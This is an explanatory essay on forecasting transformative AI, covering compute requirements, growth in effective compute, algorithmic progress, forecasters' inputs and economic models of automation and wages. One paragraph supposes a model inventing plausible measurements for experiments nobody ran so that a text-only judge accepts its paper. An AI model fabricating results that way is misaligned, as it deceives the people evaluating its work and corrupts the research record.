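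With 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training, g is about 0.24. Each token then multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by e^0.24, or about 1.27, on average. A judge who starts with even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes

ln 9 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 9 tokens.

This is an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely the person and the model were to write each token. Real people notice much less, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a slowdown factor. With a factor of 100, chosen here for illustration, a person would need about 900 tokens. If the model's papers are 10,000 tokens long and must fool this person to the end, g has to fall to

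ln 9 × 100 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.022,

which takes about 3 × 10^30 FLOP according to the scaling law. That is close to Cotra's short-horizon median of 10^31.

The result is extremely sensitive to the slowdown factor. Ten times as much compute reduces g by only 30%, so reducing g tenfold takes about three million times as much compute. If people were ten times better at spotting the model than the example assumes, the requirement would be 10^37 FLOP, above Cotra's medium-horizon median. The direct approach doesn't require estimating the brain's FLOP/s, but it depends just as heavily on how perceptive human readers are.

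Like Karnofsky's reading of the biological anchors, the result is meant as an upper bound, because a model might do excellent science in a style easily distinguished from a person's. The bound depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the tested range and on finding enough text to train on.

In 2024 Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues reanalysed the DeepMind data and found that the published scaling law fitted it poorly. Their corrected values lower the requirement in the example from 3 × 10^30 to about 4 × 10^28 FLOP.

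Developers have also stopped relying on imitation alone. They now add a lot of training that rewards models for solving problems, whether or not a person would have written the same solution. This can make a model much better at its work without making its writing harder to distinguish from a person's. An upper bound can still hold despite this progress, but it becomes a less useful guide to how much compute developers will need.

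Writing a paper is also different from doing the research. A model could invent plausible measurements for an experiment that nobody ran, and a judge who saw only the text might accept them. A judge who repeated the experiment would catch the fraud, so to pass that test the model would need a laboratory as well as more training. Even in pure mathematics, where the text contains the whole argument, one wrong step can invalidate a 10,000-token proof while adding very little to the average error.

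## From a requirement to a date

Getting a date from a compute requirement takes one division:

years = orders of magnitude still missing ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year.

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. If full automation needs 10^36 effective FLOP, as Davidson guessed, 13 orders of magnitude were missing that year. Growth of 3.6 times per year adds 0.556 orders of magnitude annually, so closing the gap takes

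13 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 23 years,

which gives 2043. At 10.7 times per year, it takes 13 ÷ 1.029 ≈ 13 years, which gives 2033. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses both rates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He takes 3.6 to be what Cotra and Davidson expected, while 10.7 comes from Epoch AI's data on what happened. The same division gives these dates for five of Cotra's anchors:

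| Anchor | Median FLOP | Date at 3.6 times per year | Date at 10.7 times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

The date implied by the lifetime anchor has already passed. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 physical FLOP. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 10^28 FLOP. The run didn't transform the economy, so the lifetime anchor looks too low, at least for the methods developers use now.

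The requirement affects the date less when growth is fast. The training requirements implied by Byrnes's figure and by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's differ by more than twelve orders of magnitude, which changes the date by 23 years at the slower rate but only 12 at the faster one.

A task-based forecast replaces orders of magnitude with doublings:

years = doublings still needed × length of one doubling.

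Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) asks when AI will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time if its time horizon doubles every 170 days. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes, and a working month is 167 hours, or 385 times as long. That takes 8.6 doublings, or four years from GPT-5's release in August 2025. Other doubling times and targets give other dates:

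| Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| 170 days | mid-2029 | early 2031 |
| 207 days | mid-2030 | mid-2032 |

This calculation doesn't include a FLOP figure, but the trend still depends on compute. Redwood Research isn't confident about extrapolating for four years, because growth in compute will probably slow towards the end of that period, while AI that can handle long tasks might speed up its own development.

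### What the growth rate consists of

The growth in effective compute is a product of four factors:

growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar × growth in training time × growth in algorithm efficiency.

Suppose companies spend 2.5 times as much on training each year, chips do 1.4 times as much per dollar, training runs last 1.2 times as long, and algorithms become three times as efficient. These are round numbers close to the recent trend, and together they give

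2.5 × 1.4 × 1.2 × 3 ≈ 12.6 times per year,

or 1.1 orders of magnitude.

Some of these factors can't keep growing for long. If training runs started at 100 days and got 20% longer every year, they would take 620 days after a decade, and a company might finish sooner by waiting to buy better chips. If the cost of a run started at $1 billion and multiplied by 2.5 every year, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, in under 13 years.

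If spending and training time stopped growing in 2030, improvements in chips and algorithms would still add 0.62 orders of magnitude per year. For a requirement of 10^36 FLOP, this would delay the date only from 2032 to 2033, because most of the growth would have happened by then. For 10^41 FLOP, it would delay the date from 2036 to 2041.

Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, and she capped its cost at 1% of the largest economy's output. She based the cap on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's US output over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

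### The dates Cotra and Davidson gave

Cotra applied this kind of calculation to her whole range of requirements to get a probability for each year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her model gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These are the chances that somebody can afford the training run, so the AI itself could come later. After considering other evidence, she put her own median for transformative AI at 2050.

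In 2022 she moved that median to 2040, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. On these figures, the probability rises by nearly 4 percentage points per year from 2036 to 2040, then by only 1 point per year until 2050. That slowdown is surprisingly sharp, though she called the numbers rough. She attributed the changes largely to more thinking and discussion rather than to events.

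She had also found that compute was cheaper than she had thought. The newest chip did two to three times as much computation per dollar as the one she had used, large companies rented chips for a third to half of the price she had assumed, and developers used about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these make compute 6 to 13 times cheaper, equivalent to about a year and a half to two years of growth at the slower rate.

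Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. In his 2023 model, the median date for AI that can do all cognitive work was 2043, and the default settings gave about 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected the step from 20% of this work to 100% to take about three years. Crossing his FLOP gap of four orders of magnitude in that time requires effective compute to grow more than 20-fold per year. At 3.6-fold growth per year, the crossing would take seven years, so his short transition depends on AI-assisted research and a rush of investment.

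In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra's and Davidson's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close to the data, but that they did not account for training runs getting longer. They also expected algorithms to improve by 30% per year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%.

The arithmetic shows how much this one mistake mattered. Without algorithmic progress, their 3.6 becomes 3.6 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.8. Multiplying that by 3.0 instead of 1.3 gives 8.3 times per year, and the date for 10^36 FLOP moves from 2043 to 2034. Correcting everything else moves it by only one or two more years. (Crox himself put the original growth rate at about 2.5 times per year and the updated one at about 12, which makes the total error larger.)

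Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox also lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, with 2022 as the base year. The model gives late 2034 with faster growth alone and 2032 with the lower requirement alone.

To get the lower requirement, Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024, which he put at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% of tasks to 100% takes six orders of magnitude. This replaces Cotra's biological anchors with a judgement about tasks, which Crox concedes is hard to base on data. About half of the move to 2030 therefore depends on an unmeasured number, although algorithmic progress was the largest measurable error in the growth rate.

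### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it matched the 2012 network AlexNet. The 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed therefore halved about every 16 months, making the algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient each year.

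She then assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on improving an image-recognition score but can't do the same for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said she had done very little research on this part of her forecast.

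Using the 16 months unadjusted would have moved the date in the example from 2043 to about 2039. So most of the error was already in the source, which was one of only two systematic studies she knew of. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. AlexNet's score was impressive by 2012 standards but left later researchers little to gain, whereas the most advanced AI still had much room for improvement.

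| Estimate | Time for the compute needed to halve | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast in 2020 | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields, as Christiano read it | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI in 2022 | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Epoch AI in 2025 | 7.6 months | 3 times |

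The threefold gain in the last row appears in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* and includes better training data as well as better techniques, so the rows don't all measure quite the same thing.

Estimates for language models also have a selection problem, because they usually come from comparing models released by different developers rather than from controlled experiments like Hernandez and Brown's. Suppose one company has ten times as much compute as another and algorithms twice as good. Its model performs as if it had 20 times as much compute, and a researcher who sees only the compute and the scores will credit the whole gain to compute. If compute then rises tenfold and algorithms improve threefold the next year, the real gain is 30 times. The researcher expects a gain of 20 times from compute alone, and so credits algorithms with a 1.5-fold improvement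 instead of a threefold one.

The bias reverses if the best algorithms come from developers with little compute, who have more reason to use it efficiently. In simple simulations, the bias can distort estimates by up to a factor of four. If physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 per year, the 10^36 date would be 2038 with algorithms improving by a factor of 1.5 per year, and 2030 with a factor of six.

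### One bad number or a bad method

Alexander thinks Cotra's method was sound but that misjudging one parameter ruined the result. In his view, AI has grown as smoothly and measurably since 2020 as she assumed. A forecaster who had guessed algorithmic progress correctly in 2020 would have reached a date close to the ones people give now.

But the model gave that outcome a probability of under 10%. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explained that this was overconfident because the model treated uncertain quantities, such as the halving time of hardware prices, as single fixed values. This made its range of dates too narrow. The blogger nostalgebraist had also noted in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress depended on one paper about image classifiers.

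Other critics think the method itself was unsound. Rough guesses can work surprisingly well when you multiply several together, because some come out too high and others too low. If each of five guesses is typically wrong by a factor of two, the combined error is usually about

2^√5 ≈ 4.7,

not 2^5 = 32. But this works only when the guesser knows enough to get each number roughly right, as people can with the number of car dealers in a country. According to these critics, nobody knew enough about transformative AI to do that, and averaging six anchors couldn't help if none of them had much to do with the answer. They point to the evolution anchor, in which nearly all the computation happens in tiny worms.

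Alexander replies that the high and low anchors cancel out. The model's dates barely change if you keep only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. That answers the complaint about worms, but not the one about whether a brain-sized network is relevant. The model also left a lot of freedom in choosing the inputs. At least one reader who replaced Cotra's numbers with his own soon after the report came out got a median of about 2030.

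The critics add that some recent progress came from developers letting models reason for longer before they answer, a change Cotra hadn't modelled. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers this a small deviation on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

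I think the record supports Alexander on growth but provides little evidence about the compute requirement. Nobody has built transformative AI, so we can't check whether it takes 10^32 FLOP or 10^36. A date that looks right after one correction might still be based on a wrong requirement.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, found a problem in the requirement itself. Cotra estimated that 2020 algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, based partly on comparisons of human-made devices with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons have almost nothing to do with the state of algorithms in 2020 and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

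Her model subtracts only the algorithmic progress made after 2020, so it matters which year's algorithms her figure describes. If it was right for the algorithms of 2010, the model leaves out a decade of progress. At 1.3 times per year, that decade lowers the requirement 14-fold, which is easy to overlook. At three times per year, it lowers the requirement 59,000-fold and makes the date nearly five years earlier. If the figure was right for 2030, the date becomes later instead. The faster algorithms improve, the more important it is to know which year an estimate belongs to.

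### What other forecasters put into Cotra's model

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model but kept its compute requirements.

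| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the compute needed to halve through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

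The questions didn't match Cotra's inputs exactly. For example, the superforecasters predicted a chip's retail price, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get. The superforecasters' figure for algorithms covered only image recognition up to 2030.

With these inputs, the chance that somebody could afford the training run by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved to around 2090. The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs gave a date of about 2065, and their most conservative ones gave a date after 2100. Spending made the biggest difference. If the trends in the table continued to 2050, the largest run would use about 4 × 10^33 physical FLOP on Cotra's figures and 2 × 10^28 on the superforecasters' figures. The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress offsets only part of that gap.

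Parts of the forecast were soon out of date. Hadshar reports that by 2023 the most expensive training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, and that compute was cheaper than the bottom of their 90% range. One team noted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data on chip prices. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted higher prices than those already available.

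But Cotra's starting point was further off in the other direction. Multiplying cost by FLOP per dollar gives 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP for her largest run in 2025 and 2.5 × 10^25 for theirs in 2024. Epoch AI's figure for the start of 2025, 5 × 10^25, is much closer to theirs. Her overestimate of compute partly offset her underestimate of algorithms. (She had already become more doubtful about a $1 billion run by 2025 when she revised her forecast in 2022.)

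The superforecasters' own expectations were later still. The model with their inputs gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Hadshar thinks they probably wouldn't have accepted the model's assumptions. The survey also defined transformative AI as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year, which is much more demanding than somebody being able to afford a training run. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance that, by 2070, AI could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly.

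The forecasters' answers weren't entirely consistent. The forecasters put the chance of 15% growth by 2100 at 3%, lower than their figure for 2070, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. They also gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Their forecasts are useful evidence of how sceptical careful outsiders were in 2022, but the exact percentages don't mean much.

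### Forecasts since then

Epoch AI also turned its direct approach into a model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's default median as 2036, with a 70% chance of arrival by 2050. These defaults extrapolate past trends and aren't the overall view of Epoch AI's staff.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts, uses an earlier milestone called the automated coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

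AI Futures Project first used METR's time horizons to estimate the compute an automated coder would need. In August 2026 it added two other methods, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

A simplified version of the uplift method uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

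The present uplift is hard to measure. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, staff put it at 4 on average, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would put the date at April 2030. The growth rate is also uncertain. The estimate in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure was a median among 30 heavy users and the second was an average from a different survey.

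All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he takes as some reason for more confidence. I give that agreement limited weight because the methods differ only in how they set the compute requirement, and the same projection of effective compute then converts each requirement into a date. The same people also chose the inputs, and although they tried not to look at the results first, they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased.

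Kokotajlo also checks progress against *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario the group published in 2025. By its measures, actual progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario's. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, and in early 2028 at 60%.

His co-authors trust the model less. Brendan Halstead lowers its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. Eli Lifland pushes his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages. In an earlier discussion, AI Futures Project attributed the biggest difference between its authors' overall views, apart from the model's inputs, to a "pure vibes-level difference" about coding agents.

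| Forecast | What has to happen | What the date rests on | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, 2020 | Somebody can afford to train transformative AI | Brain-based compute and trends | 50% by 2052 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The world economy grows over 15% in a year | Judgement | 3.75% by 2070 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Brain-based compute, task shares and trends | 50% by 2043 |
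| Epoch AI's direct approach | Transformative AI | Scaling laws and trends | 50% by 2036 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Judgement | 50% by 2042 |
| Crox, 2025 | AI can do all economic tasks | Task shares and compute trends | around 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Time horizons, compute trends and judgement | 50% by mid-2028 |
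| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | Uplift, revenue, time horizons and judgement | 60% by January 2030 |

Much of the spread in this table comes from forecasting different milestones. A company could stop needing software engineers years before machines can do every job, and even then the economy might never grow by 15% in a year. The AI Futures Project also makes its August forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any delay that governments might impose.

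## From capable machines to most of the economy's work

Most of these forecasts give the year when machines could do the work. Before machines do most of it, they must also cost less than people, since a law firm wouldn't use even a flawless AI lawyer at $100,000 an hour. There must also be enough machines, and employers must be willing to use them.

### What a machine worker costs

Epoch AI assumes in GATE that a dollar's worth of chips performed 10^18 FLOP per year at the start of 2025. Dividing a digital worker's yearly compute by that figure gives the value of the chips the worker needs. Based on failures in an American supercomputer, Epoch AI also assumes that 30% of chips wear out each year. A company can rent chips instead of buying them. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines prices from many cloud providers, puts the rent of an H100 at $2.82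 per hour.

| Compute for one worker | Value of chips | Wear per year | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year (Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain) | $30,000 | $9,000 | $2.82 |
| 10^24 FLOP per year (GATE's hardest task) | $1 million | $300,000 | $89 |
| 3 × 10^28 FLOP per year (10^21 FLOP/s, among the highest brain estimates) | $30 billion | $9 billion | $2.8 million |

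Epoch AI puts world output at about $110 trillion a year and the workforce at 3.6 billion, which averages about $30,000 of output per worker. The machine in the first row would therefore cost much less than the value of a worker's output almost everywhere. The second costs about as much per hour as the experts Mercor hires, and the third would be too expensive for anyone to use.

Even on the lowest of these estimates, replacing every worker in the world would take 3.6 billion H100s, about 12,000 times the computing power that Epoch AI assumes was available for running AI in early 2025. The chips would cost about as much as the world produces in a year. Even with enough money, they couldn't be made quickly, because a chip factory takes about two years to build.

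### Why one forecast came out at 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, asked whether AI would do most human work for under $25 an hour by 2043. They listed ten things that would have to happen and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
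| AI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
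| All ten | 0.4% |

The requirement that running costs be low enough has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the brain's compute at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Matching that with H100s at $2.50 per hour each would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per hour, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times too much. They expected chips to become only 10 to 100 times cheaper per operation, so most of the saving would have to come from AI that needs far less compute than their estimate for the brain.

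To allow for that, they spread their probability evenly over ten possible requirements, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less up to 10^25 or more, with 10% on each. A machine that needed 10^16 would almost certainly be cheap enough. One that needed 10^17 would be cheap enough if chips improved at least 100-fold, to which they gave 48%. The chances for 10^18 and 10^19 were 8% and 2%. Together these give

10% × (100% + 48% + 8% + 2%) ≈ 16%.

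Their assumption about prices has held up well. They chose $2.50 as an optimistic figure when the cheapest cloud price was $4.76. SemiAnalysis's index fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 until March 2026. Nvidia's newer B200 rents for $3.68. If it does about 2.2 times as much arithmetic as an H100, the compute they priced at $2.50 now costs about $1.67. That is a 1.5-fold improvement in three years, while their trend of 27% per year would have given a twofold improvement.

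Their estimate of the brain's compute is more doubtful. They raised earlier estimates by about three orders of magnitude because real neurons are complex, and by another two because neurons compute whether to fire even when they stay silent. But Carlsmith's total already includes that computation. Dropping the second increase leaves 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, or roughly $3,000 to $30,000 per hour at current rental prices, which is still far too expensive.

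If a worker needed 10^21 FLOP/s, better chips probably couldn't make it affordable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that a million H100s would use about $100,000 of electricity per hour, including cooling. Epoch AI cites an estimate that conventional chips could eventually do about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision, about 400 times the efficiency of these H100s. The electricity would then cost about $230 per hour, still nine times the limit on the worker's total cost.

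At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, by contrast, the machine would already be cheap enough to run. Raising the cost factor from 16% to 100% increases the forecast from 0.4% to 2.5%. Chip production should also become easier, and setting that factor to 100% too gives 5.4%. The compute requirement is therefore the most important input, but the forecast would stay low even with both factors at 100%.

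Another large reduction comes from how long AI might take to learn. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a cook who improves a soufflé after each attempt can't bake the next hundred at once. If AI needed decades of practice in real time, as people do, then algorithms and chips that arrived by 2043 might not produce AI chemists and lawyers until 2073. Language models learn a lot of chemistry and law from text without such practice, though text doesn't contain everything workers know. Their 40% chance that AI will learn faster than people looks low for office work and more reasonable for jobs that people learn with their hands.

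They also admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The last five alone multiply to 38%. Multiplying is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and they say theirs are. Such probabilities are hard to estimate because a world that already had cheap, fast-learning AI could use it to design robots and run factories, and readers have little experience of such a world.

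### When people still do some of the tasks

Cheap, plentiful machines might take over half of all tasks while people still do the other half. A restaurant in that position could cook unlimited meals, but it couldn't serve many more with the same two waiters. How much the whole economy gains depends on how easily more of the machines' work can substitute for the work that still needs people.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5 and waiting becomes 1% more expensive relative to cooking, firms use about 0.5% less waiting relative to cooking. Epoch AI combines all tasks into a single quantity of labour, T:

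T = (average of T_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

T_i is the amount of task i that people and machines do together. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

T = 1 ÷ (average of 1/T_i).

Suppose T_i starts at 1 for every task, so T is also 1. Machines then supply unlimited labour in half of the tasks, where 1/T_i falls to zero. If people can't change jobs, 1/T_i stays at 1 in the other half, so its average across all tasks is 0.5 and T doubles. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, each of those has twice as many people, so the average falls to 0.25 and T rises fourfold. With 90% of tasks automated, T rises 10-fold if people stay where they are and 100-fold if they move.

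Output at first rises by less than T, because workers also need buildings and equipment. By default, GATE raises T to the power of 0.65. Until investment in other capital catches up, a fourfold rise in T makes output 2.5 times as large, and a 100-fold rise makes it 20 times as large.

The elasticity matters enormously. Here are the multiples of T for Epoch AI's default and the two ends of the range it considers, along with the example above:

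| Elasticity | 50% automated, people stay | 50% automated, people move | 90% automated, people stay | 90% automated, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (low end) | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 (default) | 2.9 | 5.8 | 35 | 350 |
| 0.83 (high end) | 32 | 64 | 100,000 | 1 million |

Epoch AI derived its default elasticity from research that estimated the economy-wide value at between 0.45 and 0.87. That research measured how easily capital replaces labour, which may be a poor guide to how easily one task replaces another.

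There may be no single elasticity of substitution between tasks. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin object that GATE uses the same elasticity for every pair of tasks, even trimming hedges and driving a bus. A barber has to wash a customer's hair before cutting it, so those tasks go together, but their own podcast would do fine without a transcript. A program now writes most of the transcript, but without the program they probably wouldn't have one, so automating the task saved them little work.

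### Growth in GATE

GATE produces very fast growth despite these bottlenecks. Epoch AI reports that the world economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual 3% per year for roughly a decade while machines take over more tasks. Spending on compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model came out. Most of that money has to be spent before AI brings in much revenue.

With its default settings, GATE immediately assigns 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion per year. That is about 100 times Epoch AI's estimate of what companies were spending in 2024. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and links it to the assumption that software can replace people in every task without equipment such as robots. The model also assumes a single planner who knows in advance how much automation each investment will produce, whereas real investors face uncertainty and competitors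 who can copy their discoveries. Optional settings account for both problems.

GATE's default forecast for 2027 is 23% growth in the world economy. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of that at about one in a thousand. They note that average productivity would have to jump everywhere, including among people who mine ore by hand and clean houses. Under GATE's production function, raising the automated share of tasks from 10% to about 21% in a year is enough for 23% growth if machine labour is unlimited in automated tasks and displaced workers move to other tasks at once. Both conditions are very unlikely to hold within a year.

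Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, was much more favourable and recommended publishing it. He particularly liked how it separates software from hardware. Better software speeds up every chip already in use, whereas a better chip design helps only the chips that companies buy afterwards.

He mainly criticized the fixed elasticity. An AI that answers routine legal questions may at first make an experienced lawyer more valuable, because she can spend her time on difficult cases. A later version may supervise or replace her. A fixed elasticity can't represent that change, and he suspected that many of GATE's results would not hold if the elasticity could vary. He also wanted more discussion of new tasks, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs. And he doubted that companies necessarily invest too little in AI research, since they ignore some of its dangers as well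 as some of its benefits.

### Acemoglu's much smaller estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He started with the roughly 20% of work that AI could affect, judged that firms could profitably automate 23% of it within the decade, and assumed that doing so would save about 14% of the cost of those tasks:

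20% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

The saving came from experiments in which AI helped people write documents and answer customers. The 23% came from a study of computer vision and may not apply well to language models.

GATE's formula gives a much larger gain for the same tasks. In Acemoglu's estimate, AI affects 4.6% of work (20% × 23%). If machines supplied unlimited labour for that work and people moved to other tasks, T would rise by 10% and output by 6%, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. That is more than nine times his figure. He assumes that AI makes each affected task somewhat cheaper, while GATE assumes that machine labour can become almost free and release everyone who did those tasks.

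The rest of the difference comes from the share of tasks. In GATE, machines take over most tasks within two decades, whereas Acemoglu estimates only 4.6% within one. His estimate is sensible for the assistants in those experiments if firms adopt them gradually, but it is a weaker forecast for a decade in which AI gets much better, because all three of his numbers could rise.

### Restrepo and the price of replicating a worker

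Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, skips the decade Acemoglu studied and asks where the economy ends up once AI can do all work and compute keeps growing. He defines AGI as knowing how to turn compute into every kind of work, whatever it costs. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend him for defining it in economic terms. In his model,

work done = human labour + compute ÷ α,

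where α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of a person's work.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. Possible examples he gives include producing energy and feeding people. He calls work supplementary if it can stay fixed while everything else grows, and suggests hospitality, the arts and judging as examples. Benzell and Fradkin's transcript would probably count as supplementary. In GATE, every task is a bottleneck because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is always below 1.

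He shows that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, because any kind left entirely to people would hold back everything else, and moving some compute to it would raise output. From then on, a worker is worth the compute she saves. Her wage can't exceed the price of the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work she can do, because an employer could buy that compute instead. If replicating one worker takes 10^15 FLOP/s and another 10^17, the second can earn up to 100 times as much.

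This ties wages to the brain estimates. If an H100 could do a person's whole job, her pay couldn't exceed the cost of renting one, which is now $2.82 per hour. But Restrepo also proves that if labour and compute are the only scarce resources, total wages can't fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up their own economy without AI and produce as much as before.

For both results to hold, compute must become more expensive than it is now. Worldwide pay averages roughly $10 an hour, assuming labour receives 65% of output and people work 2,000 hours a year. If an H100 could replicate an average worker, its rent would have to stay above about $10 an hour. That is plausible while chips are scarce, since companies would bid up the price of a machine that can do anybody's job. The guarantee weakens if people also need land and energy that AI companies want, although Restrepo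 expects AI to help expand the supply of both. It also covers only the total, so many individuals could lose while others gain.

Even with higher wages, workers would receive a shrinking share of income. That share can't exceed

compute equivalent of all workers ÷ (compute equivalent of all workers + machine compute).

At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 3.6 billion workers provide the equivalent of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP/s. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's present computers at 10^21 FLOP/s, so the limit that compute places on labour's share of income has little effect today. Once machine compute equals that of the workers, labour can receive at most half of income. If machine compute reaches 1,000 times the workers' total, labour can receive at most about 0.1%.

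The transition could be smooth or abrupt. If AI can already do a job but chips are scarce, firms automate it gradually, and workers have time to move. If chips are plentiful and only the software is missing, a discovery can suddenly make a skill much less valuable. Workers whose tasks can't yet be automated may earn a large premium until the next discovery removes it.

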